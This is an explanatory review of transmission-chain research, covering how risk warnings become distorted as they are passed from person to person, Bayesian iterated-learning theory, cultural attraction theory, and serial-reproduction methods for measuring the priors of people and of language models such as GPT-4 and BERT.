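*Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain* (Manis, Cornell and Moore, 1974) examines the influence of the next listener. Two earlier experiments had found that, after a week, students remembered more of the arguments that suited the audience they expected to address. Manis and colleagues were not satisfied with those experiments because the students were preparing for a speaking competition and had an obvious reason to concentrate on arguments that would please the sponsor.

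In their own first experiment, 96 women students heard a neutral speech about legalizing marijuana. Each then had to summarize it, without warning, for a partner who supposedly couldn't hear it. The partner was actually a recording that spoke either for or against legalization. Judges listened to the summaries and rated how favorable the original speech must have been. When the women knew the partner's opinion from the start, the gap in ratings between summaries for supporters and those for opponents widened as the delay increased, up to about 12 minutes. A later experiment found the same effect with a delay of 23 minutes.

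Some of the women learned their partner's opinion only after hearing the speech. When the researchers analyzed these women's summaries separately, they found no reliable effect, but the summaries did not differ significantly from those of the women who had known the opinion earlier. It is therefore still unclear how much of the slant comes from how people speak and how much from how they listen.

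Manis and colleagues counted the arguments for and against legalization and found no difference between the two sets of summaries. The slant was presumably in the phrasing or emphasis, which a fidelity score that counts content units would not have detected.

The experiment is less informative about the speaker's own attitudes, because all the women favored legalization. The researchers wanted to recruit opponents too but could not find enough. As the delay increased, summaries for supporters became more favorable, while summaries for opponents did not change significantly. Manis and colleagues suggest that a woman's own opinion reinforced the influence of a partner who agreed with her and largely canceled the influence of one who disagreed. Their explanation is plausible, but testing it would require speakers who opposed legalization.

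Despite the article's title, these experiments measured only one step of transmission. In a longer chain, the slant might build up if every listener held the same view, while alternating supporters and opponents might cancel out each other's influence.

Speakers seem to have a reason to please the next person. In another experiment, 24 students who favored legalization rated people who had summarized speeches on the subject. They gave higher ratings to those who relayed a favorable speech, even though they knew the speakers were not giving their own opinions. The students also judged what the original speech had been like. On average, they did not adjust for the speaker's position on the issue, though they knew it, so a slant that one speaker introduces will probably reach the next listener uncorrected.

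## How warnings about risk change as they are passed on

A speaker's slant can matter a lot when the message is a warning, because people learn about most hazards from somebody else. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, proposed that a hazard's effect on society depends on both the physical harm and how people and institutions relay information about it. They described scientists, journalists, activists, public agencies and circles of friends as amplification stations, which can strengthen or weaken parts of a message. A station can do this both when it interprets the message and when it composes its own version.

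Amplification in this sense isn't always a mistake. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, but it led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. Kasperson and colleagues thought such reactions could account for real costs that technical estimates of risk leave out. They also described attenuation, where the public takes little interest in a serious hazard, such as radon gas in homes or driving without a seat belt. Their framework was not a tested theory, and it does not predict which hazards people will amplify.

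### Conversations about triclosan

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, tested part of this framework with chains of people talking about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was in dispute. They invited 12 people to each of 15 chains. Some didn't turn up, so the chains had between 7 and 12 members, and the researchers analysed only the first ten positions. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles from the first page of Google results, then talked about triclosan with a second person for as long as they both liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on.

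Unlike the volunteers in Allport and Postman's rumor experiments, these listeners could ask questions, but much of the information still disappeared. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information across all the conversations. In a chain they present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30, the second passed on 13 of them, and three reached the end, all distorted. Members of that chain also introduced seven new pieces, two of which lasted. Across all the chains, information was most likely to disappear at the first two positions, after which the chance of losing a given piece settled at about 20% per hop. At that rate, half of the remaining original information disappears about every three hops, whereas the losses in the rumor chains had leveled off.

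The chains' messages also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's at the first position, and 87% was missing by the tenth. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding. Part of the increase is expected because shorter messages overlap less by chance. If two people each picked 8 of the 61 pieces of information at random, about 87% of one person's picks would also be missing from the other's. Still, the chains did not converge on a common set of facts.

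The balance of positive and negative sentences changed more consistently. Two coders marked each of the informed speaker's sentences as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. Positive and negative sentences both became rarer, but the positive ones disappeared faster. In the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the counts, the number of positive sentences at the tenth position was about 11% of the number at the first, compared with about 24% for negative sentences. So "amplification" here means that negative sentences made up a larger share of the message as it got shorter, although the last listeners heard far fewer of them than the first did.

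### How speakers' views shape the message

People who thought triclosan was more dangerous tended to pass on less of the good news about it and more of the bad. The correlation was weak (0.25), and participants reported their views after the conversations, so talking about the dangers could have caused some of the worry. Almost no participants had heard of triclosan beforehand, so the researchers had estimated their earlier views by asking how they felt about chemicals in food and cosmetics.

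Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, provide better evidence on whether readers' existing views affect what they pass on. They repeated one step of the experiment with 141 participants, who read the same articles and then wrote a message about triclosan for someone else. Before reading, participants rated their concern about triclosan, having been told only that it was a chemical in everyday products. Those who were more concerned at that stage tended to write more negative messages, with a correlation of 0.29. Since everyone had read the same articles, their existing views probably affected their messages, though only modestly.

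The same experiment gives less support to the idea that people generally prefer to pass on bad news. The articles were 36% negative, 9% positive and otherwise neutral. The half of participants who had not first completed a stressful task wrote messages that were 43% negative and 13% positive, so they had mainly cut neutral material. Among non-neutral statements, the negative share fell from 80% to about 77%. One step may be too few to show a trend, and the share was already so high in the articles that it had little room to rise. But this imbalance in the articles also means that the chains in the original experiment began with much more bad news than good.

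The stressful task was a job-interview speech followed by mental arithmetic, in front of two interviewers who showed no emotion. The articles raised concern by 11 points out of 100 among participants who did this task, compared with 23 points in the unstressed group. The stressed participants' messages were also less negative. Popovic and colleagues caution that stress caused by the hazard itself, such as an epidemic, might have the opposite effect.

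Moussaïd and colleagues also modeled how a message changes its listener's view:

new view = old view + *s* × (negative share of the message − old view)

Views run from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and *s*, the strength of the influence, was estimated at 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.3 and hears a message that is 80% negative would move to about 0.53. However, the line fitted to the data also contains a constant of −0.14, which the model leaves out. Taken literally, the fitted line implies that a person whose message exactly matched their old view would have become less worried. This drop may only be because the "before" question was about chemicals in general and the "after" question was about triclosan, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to whether people ended up more worried overall.

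In computer simulations, each speaker updated their view in this way and then added or removed statements to suit it. A balanced message became alarming in a chain of worried people and reassuring in a chain of relaxed ones. After 50 steps, most messages were strongly one-sided, and even a neutral message among neutral people could become alarming or reassuring by chance. The simulations produced these shifts without assuming a general preference for bad news. The real participants began fairly worried about chemicals, with an average rating of 0.65, which may have been enough to make the triclosan chains more negative.

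### Nuclear power and food additives

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested how messages about nuclear energy and food additives change as people pass them on. They chose these topics because they differ in dread, the fear that people feel toward hazards they see as uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Participants did report more concern about nuclear energy. The first person in each chain read four balanced documents on one topic, about 1,500 words in total with 21 positive and 21 negative statements, and wrote a message for the next person. Each topic had seven chains of eight people. The study had 154 participants in total because each chain also forked, which allowed the researchers to give one branch the original documents again.

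Averaged over all positions in the chains, 74% of the statements that took a side on nuclear energy were negative, as were 65% of those on food additives, compared with 50% in the source. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. Jagiello and Hills concluded that negativity grows faster for dreaded topics, but their evidence is weak because a direct test found no significant difference between the two topics in how negativity changed along the chain. It is safer to conclude that messages about nuclear energy were more negative overall. The tests also treated every message as independent of the others in its chain, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

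The best predictor of how negative a person's message was was the negativity of the message they had received. For every 10 percentage points of negativity added to the incoming message, the outgoing one was about 6 points more negative. People who rated their own knowledge 20 points higher on a 100-point scale wrote messages that were about 7 points less negative. But when the researchers analyzed the topics separately, the effect of self-rated knowledge was significant only for food additives.

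People who knew more about nuclear energy also changed their own opinions less in response to negative messages. The correlation between the negativity a person received and the change in their perceived risk was 0.54 in the least knowledgeable third of participants and 0.34 in the most knowledgeable third. Even the top third weren't experts. They rated their own knowledge between 39 and 71, on a scale where 40 to 60 meant having read more than five articles or a book on the subject. Knowledge may not explain the difference, because nobody was assigned to learn about nuclear energy, and people who choose to read about it may be calmer to begin with.

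### Showing people the original documents again

Kasperson and colleagues had quoted Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. The fork at the sixth position tested a similar claim by giving one person only the fifth person's message and another person both that message and the four original documents.

The documents made the messages more accurate. The rate of distorted statements was 20% with them and 61% without. People who had the documents also added far more statements that weren't in the message they had received, presumably taking many of them from the documents.

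But in the nuclear chains, the sixth person's message was significantly more negative than the first person's, whether or not the sixth person had read the documents. The first person and the re-informed sixth person had read the same documents, so the obvious difference is that the sixth had also read a negative message from someone else. Jagiello and Hills suggest that this message led people to look for confirmation of it in the documents and disregard the positive information. A message can become more negative this way even if everything in it is true.

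The documents may still have helped a little. The messages of the two sixth participants did not differ significantly in negativity, but with only seven nuclear chains, a moderate improvement could easily have gone undetected. The food additive chains could not show whether the documents helped, because their messages had not become significantly more negative.

Hills said in a University of Warwick press release (2018) that the more people share information, "the more resilient it becomes to correction," but the experiment doesn't show this. The researchers reintroduced the documents at only one position, so they could not tell whether correction gets harder as a chain gets longer. The factual errors also responded well to correction, and only the slant persisted.

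### Selection, rewording and worry

Three effects can make a warning seem to grow stronger. Suppose a message states that a preservative is legal, that high doses harmed mice, and that nobody knows its effect on people. A speaker may select the negative content by leaving out that the preservative is legal. A speaker may also reword the message more negatively, changing "nobody knows" to "it may not be safe for people". And a listener may become much more worried on hearing the original message word for word.

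In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues separated selection from rewording experimentally. They passed a story containing clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous events along 92 chains of four people. Bad events survived better than good ones, which is selection. According to a Cognition and Culture journal-club post about the experiment, also titled *The sky is falling*, people increasingly interpreted the ambiguous events as bad, which is rewording.

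The risk experiments separate selection from distortion less clearly because they mainly count positive and negative statements at each position in the chain. A negative statement may have survived from the previous message, or a speaker may have invented it or made a neutral statement sound worse. In the triclosan chains, information about side effects was no more likely to survive than personal anecdotes or facts about where triclosan is used. If people were mainly selecting bad news, side effects should have survived more often, which suggests that selection was not the whole explanation.

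Perceived risk can also rise without messages becoming more negative. In Jagiello and Hills' experiment, it rose by an average of 13 points out of 100. The rise was about the same for both topics, even though messages became significantly more negative only in the nuclear chains. Reading any message about a hazard, even one that hasn't changed much, may be enough to make people more concerned.

### When reassurance spreads better

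Some experiments have found narrower preferences than a general preference for bad news. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior*, people preferred to share information about possible danger over other negative information, even when the danger was extremely unlikely. Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*, found that morally good content had an advantage in their chains, whereas a general negativity bias would have favored morally bad content. Fay, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Socially Situated Transmission*, found that the bias toward negative information also depends on the social setting.

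In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants could send their neighbors a "safe" or a "danger" signal, and an informant knew whether a disaster was coming. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, and false safe signals spread faster than true danger signals. The follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, found that when a disaster was coming, false safe signals reached more people than true danger signals in the first round but fewer in later rounds.

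These results are compatible with those from the triclosan and nuclear chains because the participants had different choices. People in a network decided whether to send a signal, whereas people in a chain had to pass something on and decided only what to include. Stubbersfield (2022) reviewed such biases and concluded that some work mainly through attention and memory and others through the decision to share, so a person might remember a danger better than a reassurance and still hesitate to pass on a warning.

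It is less clear how language models change warnings. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, found that ChatGPT-3 favored negative and threat-related content, as people do. More recently, *Lost Before Translation* found that chains of Gemini 3.0 Flash made negative emotion milder, and that most anxious posts no longer read as anxious once the model rewrote them for a human. But those posts were about changing jobs. A model could also describe a hazard more calmly without losing any facts about it, or keep the urgent tone and lose the facts. Running Jagiello and Hills' balanced documents through chains of current models, and scoring facts and tone separately, would help show which happens.

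## Why chains drift toward what the transmitters expect

In the triclosan experiments, people's earlier views had only a modest effect on the messages they wrote, but a chain repeats that effect at every hop. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved that if everyone in a chain starts with the same expectations and reasons in a certain way, what the chain carries in the long run depends only on those expectations, not on the starting material.

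### How a prior changes one message

The proof assumes that people follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining expectations with new evidence:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

Here *d* is the data someone receives and *h* is a hypothesis about what produced it. P(*h*) is the prior. The likelihood, P(*d* | *h*), is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(*d*) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses. The posterior, P(*h* | *d*), is how probable the hypothesis is once the person has seen the data.

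Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, give an example. Someone says "I bought a pear at the farmers' market", but the sound that reaches the listener is slightly closer to "bear". It fits "bear" perfectly (a likelihood of 1) and "pear" slightly less well (0.8). However, people rarely buy bears at markets, so the prior is 0.1 for "bear" and 0.9 for "pear". Multiplying likelihood by prior gives 0.1 for "bear" and 0.72 for "pear", which makes the probability of "pear" 88%. The listener will probably conclude that the word was "pear". Here the prior corrects an error, but it would have caused one if the speaker had really said "bear".

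### Why chains end at the prior

Griffiths and Kalish assume that each learner samples from the posterior. In the example, the listener therefore settles on "pear" with a probability of 88% and on "bear" with 12%. The learner then produces new data from the chosen hypothesis, and the next learner, who has the same prior, sees only those data.

Suppose 1,000 chains use a bad phone line that changes "bear" to "pear", or "pear" to "bear", one time in five. Suppose also that at some hop the speakers match the prior, so 100 of them mean "bear" and 900 mean "pear". Then 260 listeners hear "bear", 80 of them correctly and 180 by mistake. By Bayes' rule, each of these 260 has an 80 in 260 chance of settling on "bear", so about 80 do. Of the 740 listeners who hear "pear", about 20 settle on "bear". The total for "bear" is therefore still about 100, even though many individual chains have switched.

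The general proof is the same count in symbols. If the hypotheses at one hop follow the prior, the probability that the next learner receives data *d* is

Σ P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) = P(*d*), summing over every *h*.

The probability that this learner then chooses a particular *h* is

Σ P(*h* | *d*) P(*d*) = Σ P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) = P(*h*) Σ P(*d* | *h*) = P(*h*), summing over every *d*.

The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the last sum equals 1 because the learner must receive some data. The prior is therefore a stationary distribution, meaning it stays the same from hop to hop.

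This shows that chains stay at the prior once they match it, but not that they get there. To show that they do, Griffiths and Kalish use a standard result about Markov chains, which are sequences where each state depends only on the one before. If every state can eventually lead to every other and the sequence doesn't just cycle, it approaches a single stationary distribution, here the prior, from any starting point. If all 1,000 speakers begin with "bear", the share of chains on "bear" falls to 25% after one hop, 13% after two and 10% after three. The original message loses influence because it enters each chain only once, while every listener applies the prior again.

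A clearer phone line slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. If the line garbles only one word in a hundred, 91% of the chains are still on "bear" after one hop and 40% after ten, but the share keeps falling toward 10%. Giving each learner more data has the same effect. Only a perfect line changes the outcome, because then nobody who hears "bear" has any reason to doubt it, so the chain stays on "bear" forever.

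So a short, careful chain may be far from its end point. It is also hard to know how long a chain must be, because the number of hops needed depends on the prior, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out (Bravo-Hermsdorff, 2023, *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*).

### Gibbs sampling

People in a transmission chain carry out Gibbs sampling, a procedure statisticians had used for decades before anyone noticed the connection. Statisticians use it to generate random pairs of hypotheses and data that follow the joint distribution P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) when they can't draw the pairs directly. They start with any data, draw a hypothesis given those data, draw new data given that hypothesis, and keep alternating. After enough rounds, the pairs behave like draws from that distribution. In a chain, each person draws a hypothesis by learning from the data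 they receive, then draws new data by speaking.

Because of this link, researchers can use results that statisticians had already proved, for example that a chain's distance from its end point usually shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. They can also run chains to measure a prior, as Zhu and Griffiths (2024) did with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*.

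Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. It may reflect experience in other areas, a limited working memory or a general habit of learning, as well as anything inborn. This breadth makes the theorem widely applicable, but it also creates a risk of circular reasoning. If a researcher calls whatever a chain ends on "the prior", no result could count against the theorem. Testing the theorem therefore requires evidence about the prior that doesn't come from the chain.

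### Remembered quantities

Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, applied the theorem to things like length or loudness that vary along a single scale. They assumed that both the prior and the noise in perception follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In that case, the best guess about what one saw is a weighted average:

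next value = *w* × value received + (1 − *w*) × *m*

where *m* is the mean of the prior and *w* is the weight on what the person received. The weight is 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance), so people rely more on the prior when they saw the thing poorly or when they have a precise idea of what to expect.

Each hop multiplies the distance from *m* by *w*, so the expected value after *n* hops is

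*m* + *w*ⁿ(*x*₀ − *m*)

where *x*₀ is the starting value. Suppose people expect a journey to take 50 minutes, the first message says 60, and *w* is 0.8. The next person's expected figure is 58, which looks like an ordinary slip of memory. After five hops, 3.3 of the original 10 extra minutes remain, and after ten hops 1.1 remain. With a weight of 0.5, only 0.3 would remain after five hops.

Each person in the chain acts reasonably, because someone who vaguely remembers an unusual value will make smaller errors on average by shifting it toward the usual one. But the next person can't tell that someone has already made this adjustment, and makes it again.

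The formula for the average holds under several assumptions about memory, but the spread around the average depends on which assumption is made. Xu and Griffiths considered people who store either a random draw from the posterior or its mean, and who then reproduce the stored value either with noise or perfectly. The average moves toward *m* at the same rate in all four combinations. But if people store the mean and reproduce it perfectly, every chain converges on *m*, which leaves much less variety than the prior contains. Drift toward *m* is therefore a safer prediction than that chains will reproduce the whole prior.

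### Tests with fish and straight lines

To test this, Xu and Griffiths gave students a prior by training them to recognize the fish from an imaginary fish farm. The fish had an average width of 3.66 cm for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Each student then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted a second fish to match it. The next student in the group saw the adjusted fish. Each group had 18 students, and every student completed one step in each of 120 chains.

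The first students' reproductions averaged 4.2 cm in both groups. The last students' averaged 3.20 cm in the group trained on narrow fish and 3.68 cm in the other. The group trained on narrow fish ended with narrower fish, as expected, but the gap between the groups was less than half the gap between their trained averages. The second group also moved away from its trained average of 4.72 cm, starting below it and ending further below. Xu and Griffiths suggest that people already expected fish to be narrower and combined this expectation with the training.

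The 120 chains also provide less evidence than 120 independent chains would, because the same student handled a given hop in all of them. One student who tended to draw narrow fish would have shifted every chain. In effect, the experiment compared one line of 18 people with another.

A second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 40 students their own three chains, which started from a narrow, a medium and a wide fish. Later fish in each chain were the student's own earlier reproductions, mixed with other fish so that the student wouldn't notice. Over the second half of the chains, the average widths for the two training groups were 3.32 cm and 4.01 cm, which again differed in the direction of the training. Most students' three chains came together after about 20 hops. However, Xu and Griffiths excluded anyone whose chains did not meet, so the experiment is weaker evidence of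 how reliably chains converge than of where they converge.

The experiment with bar lengths, in which 28 of 32 chains ended on a rising straight line, is a stronger test in one respect, because there was independent evidence of the prior. Earlier research had found that people need less training to learn rising lines than other relationships. The theorem also predicts that chains will sometimes move to less favored hypotheses. Of the 24 chains that did not start on a falling line, three produced one, and one of those ended on it. People evidently gave falling lines some weight, though nine hops are too few to estimate how much.

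### Choosing the most probable hypothesis

The theorem depends on learners sampling from the posterior. A learner could instead always choose the most probable hypothesis, which maximizes the chance of being right. In the market example, such a listener would choose "pear" every time, while one who samples would choose it 88% of the time.

Griffiths and Kalish compare the two kinds of learner with a pair of invented languages. Speakers of both react in the same way to some objects and differently to others, and now and then they make a mistake. Each learner sees one object and one reaction, and has to decide which language the speaker was using. Suppose the languages agree on half of the objects and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. Their formulas then give these long-run shares for the favored language:

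| Prior for the favored language | Long-run share if learners sample | Long-run share if learners choose the most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 95% |
| 60% | 60% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Half the time, the learner sees an object that doesn't distinguish the languages. A learner with a 51% prior for one language then picks it about half the time if they sample, and every time if they choose the most probable language. When learners choose the most probable language, a chain on the other language has a 52.5% chance of switching to the favored one at each hop. A chain on the favored language has only a 2.5% chance of leaving it, because that takes a mistake on an object that does distinguish them. Neither chance depends on the strength of the preference.

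Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) argued in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that a slight inborn preference, rather than a strong constraint, could produce a feature that nearly every language shares if learners choose the most probable hypothesis. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes simulations in which the learners' preferences could evolve. One population began with a strong constraint in favor of one type of language and another with no preference. Both ended with a very weak preference for that type, yet almost everyone spoke it.

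With this kind of learner, the amount of data also affects where the chain ends up. When learners see more examples, they encounter fewer ambiguous cases and the exaggeration is weaker. A less favored hypothesis can disappear if no learner ever sees enough evidence to choose it.

It isn't clear which rule describes people better. Griffiths and Kalish cite extensive research showing that people often match their choices to the probabilities, as sampling requires. The difference matters when inferring a prior from a chain. If 95% of chains end on one form, people may have expected it very strongly or barely preferred it, depending on which rule they follow.

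### Mixed groups

Real groups rarely share one prior. It might seem that a mixed chain would simply settle on the group's average expectation, but the weighted-average formula shows why it usually won't. Suppose half of a group expects a value of 0 and gives a weight of 0.9 to what they hear, while the other half expects 100 and gives it a weight of 0.5. People in the first half move the message a tenth of the way toward 0, and people in the second move it half of the way toward 100. If the two kinds of people come up in random order, the average settles where these pulls balance:

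(0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 100) / (0.1 + 0.5) = 83

The average expectation in this group is 50, and nobody in it expects 83.

Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, in *When extremists win*, found the same imbalance in simulated chains of language learners. Each learner heard ten sentences and produced ten more. Half of the learners expected 67% of sentences to follow a grammatical rule, but held this view weakly, as if they had heard only three sentences before. The other half expected 9% and held this view more firmly, as if they had heard eleven. The average expectation was 38%, but the chains settled at 27%. Navarro and colleagues stress how hard such outcomes are to predict, but here the balancing formula also gives 27%, because the prior makes up 3/13 of each judgment in the first group and 11/21 in the second.

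Other cases are harder to analyze. In a simulation of how people sort objects into categories, mixing different learners barely changed how coherent the categories were but greatly changed their sizes. In another simulation, 95% of the learners had no preference about a grammatical rule and 5% strongly favored it. Learners who sampled a hypothesis ended up following the rule almost 80% of the time, and those who chose the most probable hypothesis almost always followed it.

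Before Australia's 2016 election, Navarro and colleagues also asked 320 real people, some American and some Australian, who would be prime minister afterward. Each person got a tip from a fictional friend who followed Australian politics but had been drinking. Sixty percent of the Americans repeated the friend's suggestion, while the Australians tended to name Malcolm Turnbull, the sitting prime minister, whatever the friend said. The researchers then simulated chains in which each answer became the next person's tip. In all-American chains, the most common answer was Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister (42%), followed by Turnbull (30%). Turnbull became the most common answer when only 10% to 20% of the chain was Australian.

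The people who have the most influence on a chain are those who change their minds least when they hear something new. Despite the paper's title, they don't necessarily hold extreme opinions. In this experiment, they were also the ones who knew the subject. An equally stubborn group with the opposite view can cancel their effect on the average.

Even a chain of identical learners can fail to converge to their shared prior if they misjudge where a message came from. Navarro and colleagues imagine jurors who each think there is a 60% chance that the plaintiff should win. Each juror sees the previous juror's vote and treats it as independent evidence that is 90% reliable, although they all heard the same trial. In the long run, 67% of votes go to the plaintiff. Because the jurors count the same evidence more than once, the group becomes more confident than any member was at the start.

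### Learners who also see the world

In the original theorem, each learner's only source of information is the previous learner, but people who pass on a weather report can usually check the weather themselves. Navarro and colleagues describe a 2014 result by Perfors and Navarro, who changed the mathematics so that learners use language to talk about things around them. Their chains ended near the posterior that a learner would reach from the prior and the world together, rather than at the prior. In their experiments, the structure of the things people had to name shaped the languages that emerged.

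A simpler calculation shows how little contact with the world it can take. Return to the journey that people expect to last 50 minutes, and suppose that it really takes 60. Each person gives a weight of 0.7 to the message, 0.2 to their expectation and 0.1 to their own rough impression of the journey. The chain then settles at

(0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 60) / 0.3 = 53.3 minutes

Without the personal impressions, the extra minutes would eventually disappear, but a third of those minutes remain however long the chain gets because each person adds a little new evidence. Better evidence would keep the figure closer to 60. This may partly explain why the soldiers' rumors in Caplow's study stayed accurate.

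### Cultural attraction theory

Anthropologists had described similar drift before Griffiths and Kalish, without assuming that people follow Bayes' rule. Dan Sperber set out the main rival account in his 1996 book *Explaining Culture*. He argued that people usually rebuild stories, customs and techniques instead of copying them exactly, and that their changes tend to go in particular directions. Versions therefore cluster around certain forms, which he called attractors, even when each act of copying is poor. He attributed attractors to psychological causes, such as what people find easy to remember, and to environmental ones, such as the materials and tools people have.

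Olivier Morin developed the theory in *How Traditions Live and Die* (2016), arguing that traditions last mainly because many people find them appealing and pass them on often, rather than because anyone copies them carefully. Chain experiments don't test whether people would choose to pass the material on, because the experimenter tells them to. A story may therefore survive twenty retellings in a laboratory nearly intact and still die out outside it because nobody wants to tell it.

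An attractor in Sperber's sense is a statistical pattern, not a force. Saying that a story became shorter because short stories are an attractor therefore doesn't explain what makes people shorten it. In "What are cultural attractors?" (2017), the philosopher Andrew Buskell examines what kind of thing the term refers to. A prior is one possible cause of the pattern. In Xu and Griffiths' formula, the prior and the attractor coincide, since *m* is both what people expect and the value that chains approach.

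The attractor can also differ from what the transmitters expect. If a phone cuts every message at 160 characters, long messages will end up at 160 characters or fewer, even if everyone in the chain expects long ones. The phone's limit creates this attractor. In the mixed group above, chains settle around 83, a value that no one expects. A prior also doesn't have to produce a single attractor. If people think that a ticket costs either $10 or $100, and sample from what they believe, their chains will keep switching between the two prices rather than settling at the average, which may be $55.

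A small, consistent slip can also move an attractor a long way. Suppose that *w* is 0.8 and that everyone writes down a number one lower than they intend. The prior corrects only a fifth of any deviation at each hop, so chains settle at five below *m*, where the correction is one and cancels the slip. A researcher who took that end point for the center of the prior would be off by five times the slip.

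Something like this could have happened with the fish. Xu and Griffiths attribute the narrow end points to what people already believed about fish, and their further experiment, without any training, also showed a general bias. But if the copy looked a little wider to participants than it was, they would have set it too narrow with or without training. An experiment could test this by leaving the original fish on the screen while participants adjust the copy. They would then have little need for memory or expectations, so if the copies still came out too narrow, the cause would probably be the adjusting itself.

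## Using chains to measure the expectations of people and language models

If a chain ends up reflecting its participants' prior, researchers can run chains to measure that prior. Asking directly often isn't enough. For example, someone asked how long men live may say 80, which doesn't show how likely they think 60 or 95 is.

In an experiment by Zhu and Griffiths, the researcher says that a man is 40, for example, and asks what age he will reach. If the answer is 78, a computer picks a random age between 1 and 78, and the next question is about a man of that age. The computer uses this range because you could meet a man at any point in his life. The researcher starts many chains from scattered ages and runs them until the answers no longer depend on where a chain began. The final answers from all the chains are used to estimate the prior.

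### Checking for convergence

The most direct check of convergence is to start chains from very different values and see whether they end with the same distribution. Comparing each step with the one before is a weaker check. Suppose each answer is 95% as far from 50 as the previous answer. After 12 steps, each step moves a chain by less than 1.5, which looks like stability, but chains that started at 0 and 100 are still 54 apart.

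Researchers usually discard the answers from before a chain converges, which wastes a lot of data. Bravo-Hermsdorff instead fitted a model of the prior to every answer, together with the evidence the participant had seen. This method makes the same assumptions as estimating the prior from the end of a chain.

More than 1,200 people in that study saw small networks with some connections hidden and guessed which of the hidden connections existed. In some versions the connections were friendships between students or coworkers, and in others they were trails between nature sites or borders between neighborhoods. People expected a smaller share of possible connections to exist in larger networks. They also expected two people with a friend in common to be connected more often than two nature sites or neighborhoods with a connection in common.

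### Remembered dots

*Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations* (Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues, 2021) reports 85 online experiments with 9,202 participants. In the main experiments, a person saw a picture with a dot on it for one second, then tried to put the dot in the same place from memory. The next person saw the dot where the previous one had put it. Each picture had about 500 chains of 20 people, and each chain started with the dot in a random position.

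In these chains, the dots on simple shapes gathered near edges and corners, and their distribution changed little after about the twentieth person. Earlier researchers had thought instead that people remember dots as closer to the centers of objects, or of regions such as the quarters of a circle.

The researchers also asked a separate group of people, who weren't part of the chains, to judge whether a dot had moved slightly between two views of the same picture. They were more accurate where the chains' dots had gathered, with an average correlation of 0.82 after correction for measurement noise, so the chains evidently reflected something real about how people see the pictures.

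Xu and Griffiths' fish experiment left open whether adjusting the copy had caused some of the drift. Langlois and colleagues tested a similar possibility by replacing the picture with a blank gray area while people placed the dot. The errors still depended on the picture people had seen, so they probably arose when people first looked at it.

But the end distribution also depended on how long people looked. When the researchers cut the viewing time for one picture from 1,000 to 200 milliseconds, the chains ended in a significantly different pattern. In the simplest version of the theory, a worse view should make chains drift faster without changing where they end. Langlois and colleagues suggest that people store a simpler version of the picture when they have less time. If so, the "prior" that a chain measures depends partly on the task.

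### Tapped rhythms

Jacoby and McDermott's *Integer Ratio Priors on Musical Rhythm Revealed Cross-culturally by Iterated Reproduction* (2017) applied the method to rhythm. Each listener heard a random rhythm and tapped it back, and their own tapping became the next rhythm they heard. *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music* (Jacoby, Polak and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with three repeating clicks in a two-second cycle and five rounds of tapping per chain.

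Americans' rhythms moved toward simple whole-number ratios. In a 1:1:2 rhythm, for example, the gaps last half a second, half a second and one second. Musicians and non-musicians gave similar results even though musicians tap much more precisely, so clumsy tapping probably didn't cause the shift. The rhythms of the Tsimane, an Amazonian people, also moved toward simple ratios, but different ones. MIT News reports that these ratios appear to match the few existing records of Tsimane music.

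The 2024 study tested 39 groups in 15 countries. Every group favored some simple ratios, and the ratios a group favored often reflected its local music. The researchers call their result a "prior" but accept that perception may not be its only source. They argue that this matters little for their purposes, because any bias in how people tap back a rhythm they hear will affect how music passes from person to person.

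### Chains of BERT's sentences

*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) applied the method to BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. A program hid a random word in a sentence, BERT filled the gap, and the program hid another. After many rounds, little of the original sentence should remain, and the new sentences should show what BERT expects sentences to look like.

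Some chains got stuck. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", BERT would restore any one of the three words from the other two, and some chains repeated the same sentence for 5,000 rounds. A chain like this looks stable but hasn't converged. The researchers fixed the problem by giving each round a one in 1,000 chance of blanking the whole sentence and starting over.

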